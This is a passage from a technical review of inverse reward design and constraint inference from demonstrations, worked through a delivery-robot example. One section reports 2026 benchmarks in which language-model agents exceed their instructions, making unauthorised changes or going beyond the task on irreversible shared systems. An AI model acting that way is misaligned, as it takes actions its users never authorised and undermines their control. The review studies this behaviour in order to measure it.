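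Those versions are unrealistically easy, because a designer who forgets lava is unlikely to build a lava detector. In the harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer scored the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and conveyed these scores in one of two ways. One used a linear formula, fitted to 1,000 examples of the known terrains, to predict the score directly from the raw numbers. The other used a classifier to first sort each square into dirt, grass or target. Both methods gave lava squares an arbitrary value.

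A robot that combined IRD with cautious planning touched lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. The pattern was much the same with raw numbers as with ready-made features, even though nothing in the robot's inputs was labelled as lava. Rewards that penalised lava's unfamiliar numbers fitted the training maps as well as the stated reward did, so the robot had reason to be careful. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier labelled each lava square as one of the three familiar terrains before passing it to IRD, and a single square mislabelled as a target was enough to draw the robot onto the lava.

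### Planning for the worst case

The results also depend on cautious planning, which is a separate part of the method. A robot that maximises expected return acts as if the average of its candidate rewards were the true reward, so it ignores how much they differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of candidate rewards from the posterior, the updated belief, and chose the route with the highest worst-case return across the sample.

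In the delivery example, the worst case is −56 for crossing the room and −6 for going around, so the robot goes around whenever its sample includes a reward with a ban. The sample size therefore implicitly sets how much risk the robot accepts. If the robot believes there is a 5% chance of a ban, a sample of 50 rewards has a 92% chance of including one with a ban. If it believes the chance is 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600, a sample of 50 has only a 3% chance of including one, but a sample of 5,000 has a 96% chance, and the robot would then avoid the room despite thinking a ban very unlikely.

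Rewards have no natural zero. An ordinary planner doesn't need one, but a worst-case planner does, because its choice can depend on the baseline even when the building and the robot's beliefs stay the same. Suppose the robot measures every return relative to going around. Going around is then worth 0 and crossing is worth +2 or −50, so the robot goes around. If it instead measures returns relative to crossing, crossing is worth 0 and going around is worth −2 or +50, so the robot crosses.

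Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the best in their trials was the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. This works fairly well for the delivery robot. If the manager's plan had only the corridor, the reference behaviour is to take the corridor, so the robot goes around, whereas if he tested with the room, the reference is to cross it, so the robot crosses. The researchers thought this reference point had worked in Lavaland because the training and test maps were so similar, and they expected the right one to vary from case to case.

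They also found it safer to choose the worst candidate reward separately at each step of the route. If one candidate is used for the whole route, that single sampled reward has to assign a low value to every kind of terrain at once, and a modest sample may contain no such reward. Choosing at each step makes the planning even more cautious, however.

They acknowledge that caution has a drawback, since a robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will avoid a giant pot of gold along with the lava. Likewise, if the building gets a fast new lift after the manager has written his reward, the delivery robot may never use it.

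Some of their other limits concern the inference itself, which requires solving many planning problems exactly. This is feasible on a small grid. The inference also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot has. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would describe what Alice wants. Finally, the inference treats a designer's errors as independent accidents, but a manager may repeatedly leave out the same kind of rule, such as those everyone in the building takes for granted.

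### Several rewards instead of one

The last of these limits matters for the most direct extension of IRD, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018). In this method, the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, which is easier than finding one reward that works in all of them. The learner treats each reward as separate evidence about a common true reward and multiplies their likelihoods.

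Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds, and a second study used a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and of fragile objects. Averaged across both studies, designing rewards for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time than designing for all of them together, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid worlds, the researchers showed participants the route that a known reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it. This measured how well people can translate a given goal into numbers, but it couldn't show which of their own wishes they would forget to include. A further set of tests found smaller average gains, with the clearest advantage where each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

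Multiplying likelihoods is reasonable if the designer thinks through each reward separately. Suppose the manager writes rewards for two floors, each with a room like this one and under the same rule, and leaves the room out both times. The ratio against a ban becomes 82 × 82, or about 6,700 to 1. But if he copied the first reward and changed only the floor number, the second adds no evidence, and a robot that multiplies the likelihoods overestimates the ratio by a factor of 82.

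*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the learner ask the designer further questions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a simpler statistical model, in which the stated reward depends on what the designer wants but, given that, not on the environment where the machine will act. This model fits a manager who states the reward without seeing the building. It would be wrong for a manager who walked the route first, and the learner could then infer more from his omission of the room.

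### Writing a reward is also behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards applies to IRD too, even though a written reward is a statement of what someone wants. Writing a reward is also behavior, produced by the writer's own planner, and the manager might have written the same reward no matter what he wanted.

The assumption that designers write rewards that work where they test them is therefore a normative assumption. It says what counts as doing the job well and supposes that people roughly manage it. The robot's conclusion changes when the assumption does:

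| What the robot assumes about the manager | Belief in a ban after reading the time-only reward | After the porter's detour as well |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the room | 5% | 31% |
| Tested with the room, β = 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Tested with the room, but thinks it is open whether or not it is | 5% | 31% |
| Tested with the room and favours the worse reward, β = −0.1 | 10% | 49% |

The third manager is the counterpart of the porter who wrongly believes in a rule. He was thorough and had the room in front of him, but his omission is still worthless as evidence because he would have written the same thing either way. Covering a situation helps only if the designer also knew the facts about it.

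Still, the IRD assumption seems safer than its equivalent for demonstrators, because a designer can run the reward, look at the result and revise it, while a porter gets one attempt at each delivery. This reason comes from general knowledge about people who write rewards, and the robot could not have found it in the reward function.

### Instructions in words

Most people who direct a machine in 2026 write sentences instead of reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already compared inverse reward design to how listeners interpret speech. Someone told that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so, but this inference works only if the speaker has looked at all the apples.

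OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) takes a similar view of instructions. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value and expects models to use judgment in situations the instructions don't address. A passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) warns that literal obedience fails in cases that people "did not fully anticipate", as in the lava problem. It also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone really wants and acts on that prediction.

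One of the Spec's examples, which Mowshowitz reproduces, involves an unstated constraint. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. An old confirmation email shows that the user once told a restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. Under the Spec, the model should mention the email and check before ordering, rather than place the order as written or quietly add an allergy note.

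Mowshowitz finds the example odd, because pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and few people with a severe allergy would order it. His objection fits IRD well. People with a dangerous allergy rarely forget to mention it when ordering food, so the omission is some evidence that the meal is for someone else or that the old note was about someone else. That evidence is far too weak to justify risking a life, so the Spec's answer still holds. But the example shows that the weight of an omission depends on what is omitted. If a user never mentions a setting buried three menus deep, for instance, that is no evidence of how they want it set.

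OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI says its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

### How agents treat what users leave out

Several tests from 2026 measure what language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, do when an instruction omits a constraint. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. They wrote 48 tasks in full, then made versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each in four software frameworks, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored every run against the task's full set of constraints, including any that the agent had not been told.

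When the constraints were unclear or missing, the agents' task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. This shows that they had complied on the full versions mostly because they were told the constraints. Without a stated rule, they acted as if anything within reach was allowed. The drop isn't a measure of bad judgment, because some of it was inevitable. Agents can't reliably obey a rule they have no evidence of, and the tasks included tools that reached protected information or acted outside the constraints.

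A test of judgment is fairer when it leaves clues for the agent to find. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios on a simulated phone in which exploring the settings would reveal what the user needed. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's earbuds so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The agent must connect the earbuds, but it must also check and change two settings, because the phone's sound is in stereo and shifted to the right, so the two listeners would otherwise hear different things at different volumes. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios.

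Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and the models they tested have since been replaced, so that percentage doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. The pattern of failures is more informative. Among 156 partly successful attempts where the clues were available, models often acted on the phone's initial state without looking further. Longer reasoning improved results by at most 1.5 points.

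Newer models differ widely on a related skill. *EnigmaForge* (2026) measures whether a model acts correctly on a problem that nobody has pointed out to it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time, the same as its overall success rate on the test, which also includes cases where the question is stated. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 22.0% of the time, although it was second best at reconstructing the facts. The test uses unstated tasks, so the scores may not transfer to unstated constraints. But they suggest that a model can reconstruct all the relevant facts and still fail to identify that action is needed.

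Agents also exceed their instructions while doing what was asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent caused an unauthorised side effect, such as changing the wrong item or messaging the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

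An agent that is unsure what its user had in mind should be more careful where a mistake would spread or could not be undone. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether coding agents do this, using 69 kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action and identified its target, and whether it placed the work on a contained system or on a shared one where errors are irreversible. The agents could act without asking for confirmation. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent, they changed something they shouldn't have or went further than the task required. Wording that put the work on a shared, irreversible system barely reduced how often they went ahead, whereas a worst-case planner given the same vague instruction would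 have held back there first.

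## How is a constraint inferred from what demonstrators avoid?

The delivery robot has its reward function, so it can work out which routes the porter passed up. The route through the room would have scored 2 points higher. If she was trying to save time and still went around, something in the room may be off limits. Constraint inference builds on this idea by taking the stated reward as given and searching for the states or actions that the demonstrators must have been avoiding.

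### A better route not taken

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, start with the strictest version of the argument. They use costs, which are returns with the sign reversed, so the porter's route costs 6 and crossing costs 4. They assume that the demonstrator always takes the lowest-cost route that breaks no rule. Any lower-cost route that obeys all the rules the learner knows must therefore break one it doesn't know, or the demonstrator would have taken it. The learner samples such routes at random. It also treats every place on the demonstrated routes as safe, and looks for a set of forbidden places that fits both kinds of evidence.

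When a demonstrator passes up a route that would serve her objective better, we can infer only that at least one place along it is forbidden. If the route through the room crosses a doorstep, a carpet and a second doorway, we can't tell from the porter's detour which of these she is avoiding. Chou and colleagues narrow this down by varying a small part of a demonstrated route at a time. If a variant differs from the original at a single point and serves the objective better, that point must be forbidden.

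In one example, the learner has to infer a U-shaped forbidden region on a five-by-five grid. Before any demonstrations there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the learner uses only the squares that the demonstrator visited, and to 3 if it also uses the more efficient routes that the demonstrator passed up. More demonstrations can't separate the last three, because no task on this grid has a more efficient route that goes through just one of the two squares still in doubt.

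They also prove that a learner can be certain only about the outer layer of a forbidden region, one step deep. To conclude that a place is forbidden, the learner has to know that every other place on some more efficient route than the demonstrator's is safe, so the forbidden place must be next to a safe one. The robot could learn for certain that the doorstep is off limits, but not that the far corner of the room is. This rarely matters if the robot can reach the corner only by crossing the doorstep.

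The more serious weakness is that the argument works only if the porter never makes mistakes. A single detour by such a porter proves that there is a ban, but a tired porter could have taken the same detour by mistake.

### Scoring a constraint by what it removes

Scobee and Sastry assume a noisy demonstrator instead of a perfect one. Their learner starts from a nominal model, which describes the task and its reward without the unknown constraints. The model can be generic, like the driving model that allows 500 km/h. It can also be a baseline, which describes the same system at an earlier time when it was well understood. Any constraint the learner finds is then a change since that time. A baseline is useful when people have habits. If the robot had recordings of the porter from last year, it could fit the reward to how she usually walks and would no longer mistake her ordinary quirks for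 rules.

Adding a constraint to the nominal model deletes every route that breaks it. The remaining routes keep their relative probabilities. Let q be the share of expected behaviour that the constraint removes, so the remaining routes had a total probability of 1 − q. They must now add up to one, which means that each becomes more probable by the same factor:

P(route | constraint) = P(route | no constraint) ÷ (1 − q)

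If N independent demonstrations all obey the constraint, this factor applies N times. The likelihood ratio in favour of the constraint is therefore

P(demonstrations | constraint) ÷ P(demonstrations | no constraint) = (1 − q)^(−N)

The returns of the demonstrated routes cancel out when constraints are compared. If all constraints are equally probable beforehand, as Scobee and Sastry assume, the best constraint is the one that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out any demonstration.

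In the delivery example with β = 1, a porter who is free to use the room crosses it 88% of the time, so q is 0.88 and each detour multiplies the odds of a ban by 8.4. Starting from 5%, the robot's belief depends on β and the number of detours as follows:

| Porter's β | Likelihood ratio per detour | After one detour | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 16% | 42% | 73% |
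| 1 | 8.4 | 31% | 79% | 97% |
| 2 | 56 | 75% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

Even a porter who chooses at random provides some evidence, because a ban would have left her with only one of her two routes.

The calculation compares two explanations for the detours, a constraint and chance slips. If the porter may use the room, (1 − q)^N is the probability that she avoids it on all N trips by chance. At β = 1, three detours in a row would happen about once in 590 sets of three trips. The cost of the detour also matters. If going around cost her ten extra points instead of two, a single detour would raise the belief in a constraint to 99.9%. A detour that cost her almost nothing would be about twice as likely with the constraint as without it, whatever her β.

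All this assumes that every detour is a fresh decision, which it isn't if the porter wrongly believes that the room is closed.

The answer also depends on how the model counts routes. Suppose the floor plan has three equally quick paths through the room instead of one. The noisy-choice model gives each path its own probability, so q rises to 0.96 and the likelihood ratio per detour rises from 8.4 to 23. One detour then raises the belief to 55% instead of 31%, even though the porter and the time she loses are the same.

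### Choosing among many constraints

A real building has many places that could be off limits. Scobee and Sastry let the learner forbid a state, an action or a feature, such as a type of floor. If the learner could combine these freely, it would always forbid everything that nobody demonstrated, since that rules out the most alternatives. The robot would conclude that every cupboard the porter left shut was out of bounds. One remedy is to restrict the learner to a library of plausible rules, and another is to penalise large sets of constraints. Scobee and Sastry instead add one small constraint at a time and stop early.

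At each step, their algorithm calculates what share of expected routes would touch each candidate at least once. It discards any candidate that a demonstration touches, adds the remaining one with the largest share, and recalculates the expected routes with that constraint in place. This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best single step available without looking ahead. Finding the best combination is too slow for large problems, but two greedy steps are guaranteed to remove at least 75% as much expected behaviour as the best pair of constraints would. For any number of steps, the guarantee is at least 63%.

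The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely improve the model's predictions. Scobee and Sastry judge this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of routes is from the observed one. In their main results, they require each new constraint to reduce the divergence by more than 0.1. The reduction equals −ln(1 − q), where q is the share of currently expected behaviour that the constraint removes, so the rule accepts any constraint that removes more than about 9.5% of that behaviour.

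That rule was designed to leave out the number of demonstrations, because the probability of a whole set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows, even if the fit is equally good. But a constraint that barely passes has a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 after a hundred demonstrations and only 2.7 after ten. In the delivery example, one detour reduces the divergence by 2.1, so the algorithm would immediately declare the room off limits. A robot that began with a 5% belief that the room was off limits should still think a ban less likely than not.

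Their 2019 experiments show the effect of this. In the first, simulated agents that preferred short paths crossed a nine-by-nine grid from one bottom corner to the other. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right almost never want to make that move. When q is close to zero, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however many demonstrations there are, so a learner can't detect a rule that demonstrators would rarely have broken anyway.

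Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. Lower thresholds produced more false positives, meaning inferred constraints that the true environment didn't have, while more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the observed routes closely, but many of its constraints were false. This is expected by chance. If 10% of agents pass through a harmless square, ten demonstrations will all miss it 35% of the time, and a hundred will all miss it about once in 38,000 times. A grid has dozens of squares, so a small sample is bound to miss some harmless ones.

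In the second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares. They had first fitted a baseline reward to people walking through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected that something was blocking the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but the ones it marked were enough to keep predicted walkers away from the rest. It also marked three clear squares, and lowering the threshold to capture the whole obstacle could have added more such errors.

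The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If the porter goes around 99 times and then crosses once because she is late, a ban has a likelihood of zero and the robot must drop it. Scobee and Sastry suggest that later work relax this condition. One simple way is to assume that a porter breaks a real rule on one delivery in twenty. Three detours would then raise the robot's belief to 96%, and a crossing on the fourth delivery would lower it to 60% instead of zero.

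*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to tasks with continuous positions and speeds, where a learner can't check every state. In the paper's example, the expert takes the longer of two routes because a lion is sitting on the bridge along the shorter one, but the learner's simulator doesn't include the lion.

The method trains a neural network to predict whether each combination of state and action is allowed. Training alternates between finding a policy that earns a high reward under the current constraints and adjusting the network to permit what the demonstrator did and forbid what only the policy did. An extra term in the objective favours networks that forbid as little as possible, which serves the same purpose as the stopping threshold. The method still requires the demonstrator to obey every constraint.

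### A limit on the size of mistakes

Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators in another way, by limiting how large their mistakes can be. They assume that a demonstration's cost exceeds that of the best permitted route by at most a fraction δ. Any route whose cost is below the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + δ must then break an unknown rule. Routes with costs between this threshold and the demonstrated cost may be permitted ones that the demonstrator overlooked.

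The porter's detour cost 6 and crossing the room would have cost 4, so the detour proves that crossing is banned if δ is below 0.5 and proves nothing if δ is 0.5 or more. If δ is set too low, the method infers a constraint from a mistake. If it is high, Chou and colleagues warn, the learner may discover very little. A hundred identical detours rule out the same routes as one, because the method doesn't treat a mistake as less plausible the more often it is repeated. A single crossing, however, is enough for the method to mark the room as safe.

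Adding the same cost to both routes can also change the result of a percentage limit. Suppose loading time adds ten points to each route, so that the porter's route costs 16 points and the other costs 14. With δ at 0.15, her choice proves a ban under the original costs but not under the new ones, although she loses 2 points either way. The fixed limits on regret that Kim and colleagues use avoid this problem because they apply to the difference between the costs rather than their ratio.

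Chou and colleagues softened the cut-off by letting the probability that a lower-cost route is forbidden fall gradually. They tested this on people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. If a person's route had cost c, they treated any route below 0.9c as certainly forbidden and reduced the probability from 100% to zero between 0.9c and c. The recovered map had the highest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some routes would get the wrong label. They chose the 10% band themselves, and with the same settings the porter's detour would count as proof of a ban.

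In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) likewise have users set δ according to how much they trust the demonstrator. Their method generates high-reward trajectories and keeps those whose reward exceeds that of the demonstrations by enough to suggest that they break a rule. On each of these trajectories, it takes the points far from anywhere a demonstrator went as the likely violations. A classifier learns the forbidden region from these points and the demonstrated ones.

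In one of Peng and Billard's tests, a robot arm could move at up to 0.58 metres per second in any direction, but the simulated user had an unstated preference for staying below 0.19 vertically and 0.48 along one horizontal axis. After 30 demonstrations, the arm broke these limits on about 3% of steps with Peng and Billard's method and 28% with Anwar and colleagues' earlier method. Peng and Billard attribute such differences partly to a conflict in the earlier method's training. When the policy and the demonstrator visit the same states, training pushes the network to both permit and forbid them, so some demonstrated states can end up forbidden.

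The method depends strongly on what counts as "far". With the distance set to zero, it would forbid nearly everything that the demonstrators hadn't visited. In a test where the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the method found 94% to nearly 100% of the forbidden space, depending on how the arm's policy was built, but only 42% to 48% of the space it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. The arm broke the true constraint on fewer than 1% of steps. An arm with plenty of free space around it can give some up, but a delivery robot that marks too much space as forbidden might also avoid the lift next to the room.

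### Bad luck, small deviations and rankings

Some apparent violations are bad luck. A person steering a boat near rocks may choose a sensible course and still drift towards them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) handles this with chance constraints, which cap the probability of entering a forbidden state at each step. The learner sets the cap as low as possible while still allowing every action the demonstrators took, so the cap in effect equals the highest risk that any of them ran.

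This works if the demonstrators ran those risks on purpose. One careless moment raises the cap for good, because the method treats it as the level of danger the demonstrators accept. McPherson and colleagues tested the approach on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. The simulated demonstrator also chose noisily, as in the noisy-choice model. The first five constraints the algorithm added were correct. The sixth was wrong and lay right on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. Because the researchers fixed the cap at 25% for every candidate, the test didn't show whether the method can estimate people's tolerance for risk.

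Another group of methods uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations that hold at the best permitted solution to a smooth problem. In these equations, the pull of the reward exactly balances the push of any constraint that the route touches. If the learner leaves out one of those constraints, the equations don't balance, and the amount left over is called the residual. In *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) add straight-line boundaries one at a time to reduce the residual, and stop when it no longer falls by more than a set threshold.

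A small residual can occur with small errors anywhere along the route. Papadimitriou and Li added noise to the recorded positions and found that ten demonstrations gave more accurate boundaries than one. They also got good results from robot-arm trajectories that strayed from the optimal path because the simulated physics was more complicated than the learner's model. However, these trajectories stayed close to the optimal path. A porter who goes around a whole room has made a different kind of choice, and inferring a boundary may be the easiest way for the algorithm to balance the equations, whatever her reason.

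As they describe it, the algorithm also always adds at least one constraint, though they note that changing a starting value would fix this. Their simulations all contained real constraints, as did the experiments by Chou, Scobee and McPherson and their respective colleagues, so none of these tests would penalize a method that always adds one. A harder test would include demonstrators who make mistakes in an environment with no hidden constraints, and count how many constraints the method wrongly infers.

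A learner can use demonstrations of any quality if somebody labels them. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), a person sorts demonstrations into groups from best to worst. The learner then infers penalties under which routes in the better groups usually score higher. This replaces absolute bans with soft constraints of different severity, so brushing against a branch can carry a smaller penalty than hitting a pedestrian.

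The main example is a point moving towards a goal past two regions, one with a penalty of 10 and the other with a penalty of 100. The method correctly identified both regions from 60 demonstrations in each of three groups: good, bad and very bad. But rankings alone don't show how much worse one group is than another, so the person also had to say that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones. With that information, the estimated penalties moved closer to the true ones.

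Labelled failures can make an inferred constraint much more accurate. In a simulated running task with a barrier 8 units from the start, Papadimitriou and Brown used 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations and located the barrier with a mean squared error of 0.07. An earlier method that received 200 good demonstrations, some of which crossed the barrier, had an error of about 70 because it placed the barrier close to the runner's starting point.

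The method makes no assumption about how large the demonstrators' mistakes are, but it relies on the person who sorts the demonstrations. If the building manager puts slow deliveries in the bad group when he means to judge safety, the robot learns a penalty that he didn't intend. If he exaggerates the gap between groups, the penalty comes out too large. He can also make mistakes when sorting. Under the standard formula for comparisons, without Papadimitriou and Brown's adjustment for route length, one judgement that going around is better than crossing has a likelihood ratio of 8.4, the same as one detour by the porter. Somebody also has to carry a parcel through the room before the manager can put that route in the bad group.

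### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made constraint inference practical for more complicated machines, but it still depends on knowing why the demonstrator departed from the reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses constraint inference to build a safety filter, which changes a machine's actions only when they would lead somewhere unsafe. Instead of a reward, the learner has a reference controller that does the task without regard for safety. The learner treats places that the controller goes to but the expert doesn't as unsafe.

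Yang and Sibai warn that if the expert departs from the reference controller for a reason other than safety, the learner counts the avoided places as part of the constraint and makes the forbidden region too wide. For example, if a porter prefers the corridor because it has windows, every robot that learns from her would treat the room she avoids as forbidden. They tested the filter on four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, and it did about as well as one trained with the true safety labels. But the experiments didn't cover the case they warn about, because their simulated experts came from safety filters that the researchers had designed to depart from the reference controller only to stay safe.

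In October 2026, Chou returned to the original idea of inferring constraints from better routes that demonstrators did not take. Many methods need examples of unsafe behaviour, either from exploration or from an existing collection. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs only safe demonstrations. It learns from them how the machine moves, then takes short stretches of each demonstration and simulates slightly different actions. If a simulated stretch would earn more reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats it as forbidden. It combines these examples with a penalty for violating the KKT conditions.

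Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-earning stretch must break a rule somewhere if the expert is globally optimal, meaning that no permitted route earns more. If the stretch broke no rule, the expert could have followed it and then continued in the best permitted way, for a higher total return than the demonstration got. That would contradict the expert's optimality. Zhang and colleagues don't expect real experts to meet this condition exactly, and they use the result as a guide. When an expert slips, a small correction would earn more without breaking a rule, and the method could mistake that correction for a violation.

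The proof also shows only that some step in the stretch breaks a rule, while training raises the average score of all the steps. If the room's doorstep were the only place off limits, the same training could teach the robot to avoid the carpet as well. In the paper's test environments, many of the steps in the selected examples did break the rules, which supports averaging over all the steps there.

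In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions that the method learned had an average overlap score of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method for fixed data scored 0.43. In the maze with a single obstacle, a robot planning with the learned map spent 4.2% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 17.4% for the earlier method. Even with the true map, the robot spent 1.8% of its time there because it cut across corners. On five harder control tasks, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97%.

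Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler version that was given the form of the constraint and had to estimate only one number. For a simulated running robot that had to stay ahead of a boundary at −3, it estimated −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same boundary, it estimated −2.05, which would exclude a strip of permitted ground almost one unit wide. They link the larger error to the four-legged robot's demonstrations, which satisfied the KKT conditions less well.

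## What if the mistake is systematic?

Most of these methods compare a hidden rule with random mistakes. On that comparison, three detours by the porter raise the robot's belief in a ban from 5% to 97%. But all three detours may come from a single mistake she made months ago. For example, someone may have wrongly told her that the room was locked. She has never tried the handle, so she takes the corridor every time.

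Let this explanation have a prior probability of 10%. The ban keeps its 5%, and slips by a porter with β = 1 get the remaining 85%. A porter who thinks the door is locked sees only one route, so she is certain to go around. A porter who obeys a ban is almost certain to, and one who merely slips does so 12% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Detours seen | Room is off limits | Porter wrongly thinks it is locked | Slips |
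|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| One | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Two | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| Three | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| A hundred | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Three detours almost rule out slips. But the ban and the false belief predict each detour equally well, so the odds between them stay at the initial one to two. The probability the robot assigns to a ban therefore levels off at 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or one third.

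This ceiling depends only on the priors. It would be 83% if the false belief had a prior of 1% instead of 10%, and 20% if it had a prior of 20%. We can't learn the priors from the detours, because behaviour on its own fits any reward.

An extreme delivery could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a flood in the corridor makes going around 60 points worse than crossing. A porter who obeys the ban would cross and accept the 52-point penalty, whereas one who thinks the door is locked would still go around. But the robot might wait years for such a flood, and even then it couldn't tell whether a porter wrongly believes in the ban itself.

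### Models of false belief and temptation

Modelling a specific mistake can help if the mistake would also show up elsewhere in the person's behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modelled two kinds of mistake: false beliefs and time inconsistency (making plans and later abandoning them).

Their simulated person follows the noisy-choice model, but her choices depend on what she expects to happen, which may be wrong. She assigns a probability to each way the world might be, such as a shop being open, and updates it when she sees something relevant. She also values a reward that is d steps away at only a fraction of its full worth:

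1 ÷ (1 + k × d)

Here k measures her impatience. Discounting of this form is called hyperbolic, and it can reverse a preference as time passes. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so she would rather have $100 today. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $110 feels like $3.44 and the $100 like $3.23, so she would rather wait for the larger one. A naive planner doesn't foresee this reversal, while a sophisticated planner does and plans around it.

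Evans and colleagues illustrate the model with people walking to lunch. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop was closer to her starting point, so she probably didn't set out for a doughnut. Unless her choices are very noisy, the model infers that she is a naive planner who prefers the cafe, but not by enough to resist temptation.

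Beth goes to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Like the porter's detour, her route could have several causes. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have set out for a noodle shop along that route without knowing it was closed.

The program calculates how probable each walk is under every combination of preferences, beliefs, planning type, impatience and noise. Evans and colleagues compared its conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments:

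- They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe. These judges rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.
- Another 71 people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. The model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk, and false beliefs and simple preferences came out ahead of time inconsistency.
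- Finally, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, by the long route. Of these judges, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, and the model gave that a probability of 59%. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The 54% figure has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. A larger limitation is that the walkers were fictional, so they had no true preferences to check against. The experiments show that the program makes roughly the same assumptions as people, and both may be wrong in the same way.

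Alice's walk is informative largely because she ignored the first doughnut shop. The robot could look for a similar clue in the rest of the building. If the porter avoids one laboratory but walks through all the others, a general rule about laboratories is unlikely. The porter might mistakenly believe that this one is locked, but there might also be a rule about that room alone.

### When a bias helps and when it misleads

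A learner that knows exactly how someone is biased can sometimes infer more about her reward from her behaviour than it could from a perfect planner's. Chan, Critch and Dragan showed this with simulated people in *Human irrationality* (2021), because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the learner's inference.

They started from the Bellman update, which a standard planner repeats until its estimates settle. For each available action, the update calculates the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. It then sets the value of the current state to the highest of these sums. Each bias changes one part of this calculation. For example, distorting the probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control, and discounting the future more heavily produces short-sightedness.

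Chan and colleagues generated 20 small random tasks with 64 candidate rewards each, simulated demonstrations and computed the learner's updated beliefs exactly. In 30-step demonstrations, seven of the eight biases were more informative than perfect planning if the bias had a favourable strength and the learner knew it. The exception was a bias that changes how people perceive gains and losses.

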